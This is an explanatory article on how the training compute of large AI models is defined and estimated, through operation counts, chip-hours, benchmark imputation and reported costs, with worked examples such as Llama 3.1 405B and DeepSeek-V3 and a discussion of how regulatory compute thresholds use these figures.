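# Tracking the scale of large AI training runs: how compute is estimated, who trains the largest models, and how the counts are used in policy

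## What is training compute, and why count it?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The largest training run on public record, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 operations (a 5 followed by 26 zeros), according to an estimate by Epoch AI. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems dating back to 1950. Many developers never publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from other information. Researchers, forecasters and lawmakers rely on these estimates.

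### What happens in a training run

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, also uses "weights" for the numbers that set how strongly a neural network's units connect to one another. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

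At the start of training, the model's parameters produce useless predictions. The training software feeds in a batch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The software then calculates which way to shift each parameter to reduce the error slightly, makes those shifts, and goes on to the next batch. A training run repeats this loop until the developer stops it, which for the largest models means processing trillions of tokens.

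Nearly all of the work in training a model is multiplication and addition. One such operation on floating-point numbers (the usual computer format for numbers with a decimal point) is one FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper written mostly at the AI developer OpenAI, estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training compute therefore grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text.

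FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips in operations per second. It relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relates to kilometres. The two are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, and others mix them. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that people also use "compute" to mean the speed of a processor or the hardware itself.

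Developers train large models in stages. They first pretrain the model on a huge mixed body of text, and often images and audio too. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little shaping for any particular use. The *International AI Safety Report* says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples, such as a large set of radiological images for a medical model. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training software adjusts its parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. The reward can be based on people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

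Pretraining has usually taken the largest share of the operations, and people still tend to speak of "the" training run as if there were only one. That habit is becoming less safe. The same survey found that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, when a "reasoning" model works through intermediate steps before it answers. (Running a finished model to answer questions is inference. It can use a great deal of compute, but none of it counts as training.)

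### How large is 10^26 FLOP?

The values 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP appear often in the databases and the laws. The largest is ten times the second and a thousand times the first, which is easy to miss when they are written as exponents. Converting them into time on a single chip makes the differences easier to grasp.

NVIDIA lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for its H100, a widely used AI chip, in a common 16-bit number format. The technical note *peak flops* explains that this figure assumes a shortcut known as structured sparsity and is twice the arithmetic the chip really performs. The note calculates the real figure, about 989 trillion operations per second, by multiplying the chip's 528 matrix-multiplying units by the 1,024 operations each one does per clock tick and by the clock's 1.83 billion ticks per second.

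No large run sustains that peak, since chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to its own methods, puts it at around 30–50% for large runs. At 40%, an H100 delivers about 396 trillion FLOP/s. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so one chip running continuously performs roughly 1.25×10^22 FLOP in that time. Dividing the three totals by that number gives the middle column below.

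| Training compute | Time on one H100 at 40% utilization | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 8 years | about 29 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 800 years | about 2,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 8,000 years | about 29,000 |

The assumed utilization has a fairly small effect on the estimate of eight years, which becomes almost eleven at 30% and a little over six at 50%. An error of one in the exponent would change the estimate by a factor of ten.

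Epoch AI estimates that the first transformer, a 2017 translation model, took about 7×10^18 FLOP to train. Most of today's leading models are based on its design. The H100 in the table would finish that training run in five hours. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. Two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems passed 10^23 FLOP as early as 2017. The first model that Epoch put above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

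### Why compute came to stand for capability

Counting operations is useful mainly because the count is thought to bear on what a model can do. The evidence for this link comes from scaling laws. In the 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. For each model they measured the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the model was certain and right every time.

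Provided there was enough data, and the model was the right size for the budget, the loss followed a simple curve:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the software cuts text into tokens. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%. With ten times the compute, the loss would be 1.78 and the probability about 17%.

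That is not much for ten times the compute, but the trends in the paper were strikingly regular and held over more than six powers of ten. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. If compute matters a lot and the details of the design matter little, then training compute alone summarizes a good deal about a model, and a developer can predict roughly what a bigger run will achieve before paying for it.

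The curve has limits. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero, since text is never fully predictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore includes a floor below which the loss cannot fall. It also treats the law as a local empirical model, because the slope differs from one experimental setting to another. The range of the original data is another limit. At six operations per parameter per token, training Kaplan and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model for their standard length takes about 10^21 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26 is 100,000 times larger.

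Users care about a model's capabilities rather than its loss, so it also matters how well compute predicts capability. Within one family of models, built the same way at different sizes, Epoch AI finds that scaling laws can predict scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) as compute grows. Across families that differ in design, data or training method, scores still rise with compute, but less predictably. Much of the difference is due to algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Efficiency rises as developers find better methods and data, so a run of 10^25 FLOP today can produce a stronger model than a run of the same size did a few years ago. The scaling-law evidence therefore supports a claim like "this developer's next model, made the same way with ten times the compute, will predict text better" much more strongly than it supports a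 ranking of two models from different companies or different years.

There is disagreement about how much weaker. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capabilities. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 research with Jared Kaplan and is now a co-founder of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has become less convinced of this. According to a Chinese-language news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said in December 2026 that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders had expected, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He added that compute remains an important foundation for AI research.

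### Who uses the counts, and for what

Researchers who study trends want a long series measured the same way throughout. Epoch AI uses such a series to estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. Rough estimates for individual models are good enough for this work because, on a trend this steep, being wrong by a factor of three misplaces a model by about eight months. Missing data on the largest models, or an error in the same direction for every recent model, is a more serious problem.

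Forecasters want to extend the record of training compute to predict how large the biggest runs will be in two or five years, how many developers will manage one, and how much the extra compute will improve capability. For the first two questions, Epoch AI combined trends in hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of training runs with the historical spread of training compute among models below the largest. The last question is harder because it also depends on the disputed link between compute and capability.

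Lawmakers need a threshold that gives a yes or no answer for each model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Developers can calculate their own totals, so a law can require them to report those directly. Outside estimates help legislators decide where to set the threshold and see how many models it would cover. They can also show that a company that reported nothing probably should have. Trend researchers can tolerate rough estimates, but near the threshold an error of a factor of three can determine whether a legal duty applies.

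Compute figures are scarcest for frontier models, where they matter most, and the companies that build those models have commercial reasons to keep the figures secret. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and listed 86 more that might belong there but whose developers had released too little information to tell. Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora were among the models without a figure. Of the 70 notable new base models that Epoch AI counted for 2023, 44 had a compute figure. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 rests on second-hand reporting about the hardware and the length of the run, and Epoch AI gives estimates of that kind a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in either direction.

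Informed people can differ widely on how much compute frontier models use, as two public statements from late 2026 show. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued against a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about 100 times below leading frontier models, which he put at roughly 10^27. Four days later McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26, and some far less. He thought outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute.

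Both men could be right, since Sacks was speaking of leading models in general and McCandlish only of "most" of Anthropic's. But readers had to work out which models "most" covered. In the replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov thought the wording was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and guessed that several of its Opus models had used less.

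## How is training compute calculated from published details?

Outsiders can calculate a model's training compute in two ways. The first uses the number of parameters and training tokens to calculate how much arithmetic the training required. The second uses the number and type of chips, the length of the run and the chips' utilization to calculate how much arithmetic the chips performed. A few developers have published enough details for both methods, so outsiders can compare the results.

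### Counting the operations

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. When the model processes one token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The forward pass, which turns the text into a prediction, therefore takes about two operations per parameter per token.

Training also needs a backward pass, in which the software starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers to find out how each parameter should change. At each layer it makes two calculations. It works out how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, because that determines how to adjust them. It also works out how the error depends on the numbers that came into the layer, because those came from the layer below, and the software needs this result before it can adjust that layer in turn. Epoch AI's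 *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. That makes four operations on the way back and two on the way forward:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers often shorten this to 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

The rule is approximate. The lowest layer's backward pass takes about half as much compute as the other layers', because it has no layer below it to correct. Updating the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but this happens only once per batch, so it adds a negligible amount of compute per token when batches are large. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports batches of up to 16 million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B.

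The 6ND formula overestimates compute when many of a model's parameters are in tables that convert words into lists of numbers, because looking up an entry requires no multiplication. The first transformer, a translation model from 2017, had 213 million parameters, about 62 million of them in such tables. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, so 6ND gives 9.6×10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got about 7×10^18. Leaving the tables out of N lowers the 6ND estimate to 6.8×10^18, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. In Llama 3.1 405B, a table of this kind holds about 2 billion of the 405 billion parameters, so the correction hardly matters for today's large models.

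A more common mistake is to use the wrong number for D, which is the number of tokens the model processed in training. That number can be larger than the dataset. If a developer has a trillion tokens of text and goes through them four times, D is four trillion. An outsider therefore needs to know both the size of the dataset and how many times the developer went through it, and some developers may publish only the size.

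Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token with the others in the same passage. 6ND counts only multiplications by parameters, so it leaves out the operations that multiply tokens' numbers by one another, which increase with the length of the passage. NVIDIA gives a fuller formula that includes them in its instructions for measuring how fast its chips can train Llama 3.1 405B. For passages of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives about 2.65×10^12 operations per token, 9% more than the 2.43×10^12 from 6ND. For passages of 131,072 tokens, it gives about 5.7×10^12, more than half of which comes from comparisons between tokens. Leaving out attention is therefore reasonable for a model that does nearly all of its training on short passages, but not for one that trains mostly on long documents.

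Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Some researchers and software tools count this as one operation, but Epoch AI counts it as two, as chip makers do when they state peak speeds. Anyone who copies a figure in "multiply-adds" into a table of FLOP without doubling it will record half the true value.

### Timing the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

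training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Epoch AI illustrates the calculation with ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI said that training took the equivalent of one V100, an older NVIDIA chip, running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed that a large company in 2020 would have used 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's specification lists a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. It also assumed that the chips reached 30% of that peak. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

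The 16-bit assumption matters because a chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets the chip do more operations per second. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. NVIDIA also advertises the larger figure for 16-bit arithmetic with structured sparsity, so an analyst who mistakes it for the ordinary 16-bit peak will double the estimate.

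When a developer does not state the number format, Epoch AI guesses it from the date and the kind of organization. Hardly anyone trained in 16-bit before 2019, for example. The MedBERT paper describes a model trained on one V100 for a week, but reports neither the format nor whether training used the chip's specialized matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that these omissions alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

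Developers publish utilization less reliably than any other input. Chips run below peak speed partly because memory has improved more slowly than processors, and partly because the work does not divide evenly among thousands of chips. The rates Epoch AI collected for large language models range from 25% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to a reported 62% for GSPMD, the software Google used to train LaMDA. LaMDA itself was trained at 56.5%. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found only weak evidence that utilization has been rising, and considered the data poor.

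A utilization rate also means little unless the number format is known. In NVIDIA's tests of Llama 3.1 405B on 2,304 H100s, utilization was 54% in 16-bit arithmetic and 43% in 8-bit. The 8-bit run processed 58% more tokens per second, but its utilization was lower because the peak speed it was measured against had doubled.

### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Meta has published more about Llama 3.1 405B than most developers publish about models of that size, so it is a good test of the two methods.

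The paper on the Llama 3 models gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta chose a dense design, in which every token passes through all of the parameters, so there is no doubt about which number to use for N. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.79×10^25 FLOP, and Meta's own figure is 3.8×10^25. (The model card, the summary sheet that accompanies the model, says only "15T+" tokens. Someone who had nothing but the card and used 15 trillion would get about 3.6×10^25, which is 4% lower.)

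The hardware method uses the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta's model card lists for the 405-billion-parameter model. This figure is easy to confuse with the 39.3 million hours for all three Llama 3.1 models. Multiplying 30.84 million hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s gives 1.1×10^26 FLOP, the total if the chips had run at full speed throughout. The operation count gives 3.79×10^25 FLOP, which is 35% of that total.

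Meta reported higher utilization than this: 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% in a late stage with passages of 131,072 tokens. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and the 41% figure would have used the hardware method to estimate 4.5×10^25 operations, about 19% above the operation count.

Attention and training on long passages probably account for most of the difference. NVIDIA's formula for utilization includes the attention operations, which compare tokens with one another. If Meta's figures also include them, the comparable operation count is about 4.1×10^25 rather than 3.8×10^25, and the chip-hours imply a utilization of about 38%. Training on long passages would raise the implied utilization a little further. Meta used about 800 billion tokens for that stage, and even if all of them had been in full-length passages, the extra work would have been at most 2.4×10^24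 FLOP, or 6% of the total. The real addition was smaller because Meta lengthened the passages in six steps.

The other is lost time. During one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Failures of chips or other hardware caused most of the unexpected ones. Meta says more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. The reported utilization measures how fast the chips work while training is running, but chip-hours may also include time spent waiting for a restart. A utilization of 41% for 92% of the time averages about 38%, which matches the figure calculated from chip-hours when attention is included in the operation count.

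That agreement doesn't prove the explanation, because the model card does not divide the hours among pretraining, post-training and idle time, and some of the 30.84 million hours may belong to work that the 15.6 trillion tokens do not cover. Even before any adjustment, the methods differ by less than 20%, a small gap for a quantity that varies by a factor of more than 60 million between the 2017 translation model and the largest runs. An external study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses agreement between methods as one way to verify the figure that a developer declares.

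### DeepSeek-V3: active parameters and 8-bit arithmetic

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model as a mixture of experts. Large parts of such a network consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing calculation selects a few of them to process each token. According to DeepSeek (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens.

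The formula counts only the parameters that are active for each token, since the others do no arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0×10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. DeepSeek-V3 would then appear to have used more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, when it used less than a tenth as much.

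DeepSeek also reported that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, and the calculation here assumes that its peak arithmetic speed is the same. Training on longer passages and post-training brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, so including them would raise a hardware estimate by less than 5%. DeepSeek trained in 8-bit mixed precision, with some steps kept in more precise formats, so it is not obvious which peak speed to use.

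| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3 | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| 6 × all parameters × tokens (wrong) | 6.0×10^25 FLOP |
| Chip time at 40% of the 16-bit peak | 3.8×10^24 FLOP |
| Chip time at 40% of the 8-bit peak | 7.6×10^24 FLOP |

The chips' 16-bit peak happens to give a better estimate here, even though the 8-bit peak is more appropriate because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic. Using the 8-bit peak would have given an estimate more than twice the operation count. The operation count implies that the chips reached about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or only 17% of their 8-bit peak.

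That works out to about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip, almost exactly the rate Meta's chips reached in 16-bit, even though DeepSeek used a faster 8-bit format. A likely reason is the time spent moving data. Tokens in a mixture-of-experts model have to be sent to the machines that hold their experts, and DeepSeek describes communication between machines as a bottleneck that it redesigned its software to overcome. The usual 30–50% range for utilization comes largely from 16-bit runs, so applying it to an 8-bit peak can make an estimate much too high.

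### What the industry's guidance says to count

Developers know their own inputs but still have to decide what to include. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, makes recommendations on this in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whatever the number format, because it considers the total number of operations to be the main driver of capability. Epoch AI does the same in its database. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, although the chip can do it in half the time. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore do more operations for the same money.

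The Forum also recommends leaving out recomputation. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them for the backward pass. This repeated arithmetic keeps the chips busy but adds nothing to the model. The 6ND formula excludes it automatically, but a developer that takes its total from a monitoring tool may include it by accident. Epoch AI also warns that such tools can be very inaccurate. Under the Forum's rules, experimental branches that the developer later discards do not count. If a developer trains several models separately and then trains them further as one system, their operations should be added together.

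The Forum and Epoch AI both prefer counting operations where the details are available, and the Forum regards this as the more precise approach. The Forum also accepts the hardware method, especially for a first look at which models might be near a threshold, but describes it as chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak speed, without mentioning utilization. That calculation gives 1.1×10^26 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, nearly three times Meta's figure, which is below the 10^26 threshold that some laws use. For DeepSeek-V3, using the 8-bit peak speed, it gives 1.9×10^25 FLOP, almost six times the operation count. The result is useful as an upper bound, because a run that would stay below a threshold at peak speed must be below it in reality, but it would be a mistake to report it as an estimate.

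The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as leaving out the word-embedding tables and the routing calculation in a mixture of experts. Its examples don't include attention, which the simple formula, 6ND, leaves out. For Llama 3.1 405B, 6ND gives a total about 8% below NVIDIA's fuller formula, so on that comparison it would fail the Forum's test. Outside compliance work, an 8% error makes little difference unless the model is very close to a threshold.

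### GPT-4 and Grok-3: when the inputs are second-hand

Epoch AI used the hardware method for GPT-4 and Grok-3, but its inputs were much less reliable than the figures from Meta and DeepSeek. It keeps the detailed calculations in separate documents, but its list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives the kind of evidence used for each estimate.

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP by multiplying figures for the training hardware and the length of the run, both from second-hand reports. When a developer has not stated its utilization, Epoch AI generally uses the rate of comparable models from the same period. The GPT-4 estimate relies on leaked information and would have to change if the leaks were wrong. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, 2.1×10^25 FLOP is about 15 million H100-hours, or roughly half the chip time that Meta logged for Llama 3.1 405B.

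Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6×10^26 FLOP. It worked this out from the length of the run and the chips xAI had, drawing on what the company and Elon Musk had said publicly. These sources are more direct than the reports about GPT-4, and Epoch AI classes the estimate as high-precision. But the sources are still xAI's public claims about itself, and because xAI competes on the size of its cluster, it has no reason to understate that size.

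At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the total of 4.6×10^26 FLOP would take about 323 million H100-hours, ten times what Meta used. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 135 days, and one of 200,000 would need 67. Those times would halve if the run used 8-bit arithmetic and still reached 40% of the higher peak. Outsiders can use these calculations to check whether a company's claims about a run's cluster, start date and total compute are consistent with one another.

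Estimates based on available hardware can be too high, because a company may not use all its chips for a particular run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, but the run used at most 16,000 of them. An estimate that assumed the run used the whole cluster would be about 50% too high.

### Which input moves the answer most?

The hardware method multiplies its inputs, so a 10% error in any one of them produces a 10% error in the result. But an outsider is likely to be more wrong about some inputs than others. The Llama run can serve as a test because its operation count, 3.8×10^25, is available for comparison. Suppose Meta had published neither the token count nor the chip-hours, and an analyst had to estimate the run's compute from other details.

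The starting point is 16,384 chips running for 78 days, which equals 30.84 million chip-hours if all of them ran throughout. Each row of the table changes only one input.

| Input changed | Values tried | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,384 chips, 78 days, 40%, 16-bit | 4.4×10^25 FLOP |
| Utilization | 30% or 50% | 3.3×10^25 or 5.5×10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit peak instead of 16-bit | 8.8×10^25 FLOP |
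| Chip count | 8,192 or 24,576 | 2.2×10^25 or 6.6×10^25 FLOP |
| Duration | 54 days or 200 days | 3.0×10^25 or 1.1×10^26 FLOP |

The alternative values are mistakes a reader could plausibly make from Meta's publications. One stage of the run used 8,192 chips, and the whole cluster had 24,576. Meta's interruption statistics cover 54 days, which a reader might mistake for the length of the whole run. The training data stops at the end of 2023, and the model was released about 200 days later, in July 2024, so someone with only those dates might assume that training took most of that time.

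Utilization matters least here, although it gets most of the attention in technical discussions. Varying it from 30% to 50% changes the answer by a factor of 1.7, and Epoch AI does not lower its confidence in an estimate because of a guess within that range. Assuming the wrong number format doubles the result. Guesses at the chip count span a factor of three, and guesses at the duration span a factor of nearly four. Mistakes can also compound. For example, assuming that the full cluster ran for 200 days would have given 1.7×10^26 FLOP, more than four times the operation count.

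Assuming that a training run lasted as long as an earlier model's is also risky, because runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). At that rate, an analyst who assumes a new run lasted as long as a typical one from two years earlier will estimate about half the true compute, even with the right chip count.

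## What can be estimated when a developer publishes nothing?

OpenAI and Anthropic released too little about GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two widely used models of 2024, for anyone to calculate their training compute by counting operations or from how long the chips ran. An analyst can still estimate it from such a model's test scores, its training cost, the price the developer charges for it and the number of chips the developer has. Epoch AI relies most on the test scores.

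### Working backwards from test scores

Training compute and benchmark scores tend to rise together. Benchmark imputation uses this relationship to estimate how much compute a model with given scores would normally have needed.

Epoch AI begins by collecting scores on tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It needs scores both for the models it wants to estimate and for reference models whose compute it already knows. For each benchmark, it then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the reference models' scores and compute. The shape suits test scores because they have a floor and a ceiling, with most of the improvement in between. In its simplest form the curve is

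score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m)))

where C is training compute, m sets the compute at which models get half the questions right, and k sets how steeply scores rise. Once k and m are known, the analyst can put in a score and solve for C. Each benchmark gives its own answer, and Epoch AI takes the median, so one freakish result can't drag the estimate far.

This works badly near the top of the curve, as an invented benchmark shows. Suppose models reach 50% at 10^24 FLOP and the curve has k = 1. A score of 73% then corresponds to about 10^25 FLOP. A score of 75% would raise that estimate by only 27%, but going from 95% to 97% multiplies the estimate by 3.4. A benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered is therefore a poor guide to their compute, because a few ambiguous questions can change the estimate substantially.

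The estimate also depends on the choice of reference models. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outscored older ones with the same training compute. A curve fitted to many old, inefficient models would therefore overestimate a new model's compute. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by using only reference models that score at least as well as a curve fitted only to Meta's Llama 3 models would predict for their compute.

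That filter helps only if the model is about as efficient as the reference models. If its developer can reach the same scores with a third of the compute, imputation will give three times the true figure. Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others and its true compute was probably lower than its scores would suggest.

Imputed figures also limit how researchers can use the data. Epoch AI imputed the training compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a study of compute trends in China. Such estimates are a reasonable way to fill gaps in a long series, but they can't be evidence that compute predicts capability, because the analyst assumed that relationship to produce them. They may also exaggerate growth in compute, because the imputed figure rises when better algorithms raise scores, even if actual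 compute stays flat.

### How far off is it?

Epoch AI checked the method with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model with known compute from the reference set, fitted the curves to the rest, and estimated the removed model's compute from its scores. It also removed the whole Llama 3 family at once, which is a harder test because models in the same family resemble one another. The ratios in the last column are derived from Epoch AI's figures.

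| Model left out | Known compute | Imputed compute | Imputed ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B (family left out) | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

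The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. When Epoch AI left out only Llama 3 405B, the estimate for that model was about a third too low. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high, as one would expect for a model that scored unusually well for its compute.

Errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B both used less than 10^25 FLOP, but the method's estimates for both were above it. Epoch AI's imputed figure for GPT-4o is 3.8×10^25. If that figure were off by a factor of five, the far end of the interval, the true value could be anywhere from 7.6×10^24 to 1.9×10^26. That range includes both the European threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 threshold in some American laws.

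The test may also understate the method's error. It leaves out one model at a time from a set of six, all from developers that released enough information to calculate compute directly. The models that need imputing come from developers that did not, and those developers may have better algorithms or data. The test can't detect an error that affects all of their models.

### Why the method fails for reasoning models

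Epoch AI doesn't use imputation for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models score higher on tests partly because they use more compute during the test, so their scores may not relate to training compute in the same way as the reference models' scores.

Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 show that estimating training compute from benchmark scores could produce large overestimates. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, 0.279. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had almost equal losses, but scored 127 and 142.5. The gains seem to have come mostly from reinforcement learning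 and other work after pretraining. That work also uses compute, but an estimate read off a curve fitted to ordinary models would have implied a much larger run than the developer needed.

Epoch AI therefore gives no compute figure for o1 or its successor, o3. It argues that both likely passed 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough hardware to train at that scale. The argument is plausible, but it relies partly on GPT-4o having passed 10^25 FLOP, which is itself an imputed estimate.

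Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared the quality of their output. Meta reported training compute slightly below 10^25 FLOP for its Movie Gen model. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 produced better video, including in human preference tests, and both companies had large computing resources, so Epoch AI concluded that both models probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. For image generators, it concluded that high quality alone did not indicate a run of that size, because Recraft V3 ranked near the top in mid-2025 even though its developer's resources made such a run unlikely.

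### What a training budget reveals

Developers sometimes mention what a model cost. An analyst can divide that cost by the price of a chip-hour to get the number of chip-hours, then use the hardware method.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $60 million, and an hour on an H100 cost $2 to $4, the training compute was between about 5×10^24 and 5×10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, a tenfold range. The low estimate assumes 5 million chip-hours at $4 each and 30% utilization. The high estimate assumes 30 million chip-hours at $2 each and 50% utilization. Using 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization would double the high estimate to just over 10^26 FLOP.

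Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip-hours would have cost about $62 million at $2 an hour, so Amodei's remark makes it unlikely that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took many times more compute to train than Meta's model. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores, 3.6×10^25 FLOP, is consistent with this. Because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either alone.

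Cost figures can mislead because "the cost of training" can mean the final run alone or the whole project, including failed experiments and salaries. Rental prices also differ from what a company pays to run chips it owns. Epoch AI estimated that the French company Mistral trained Mistral Large with 1.1×10^25 FLOP, based on a known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider. If the true price per chip-hour were 15% higher than Epoch AI assumed, the estimate would fall below 10^25 FLOP.

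Developers also compare their models with other companies'. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which comes to 8.4×10^24 FLOP using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the model at 1.0×10^25, because it beat Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks and the company had reported 1.0×10^25 for Inflection-2. Without this adjustment, Inflection-2.5 would not be on the list. The adjustment assumes that the better model used at least as much compute as the worse one, which is shaky when algorithms are improving.

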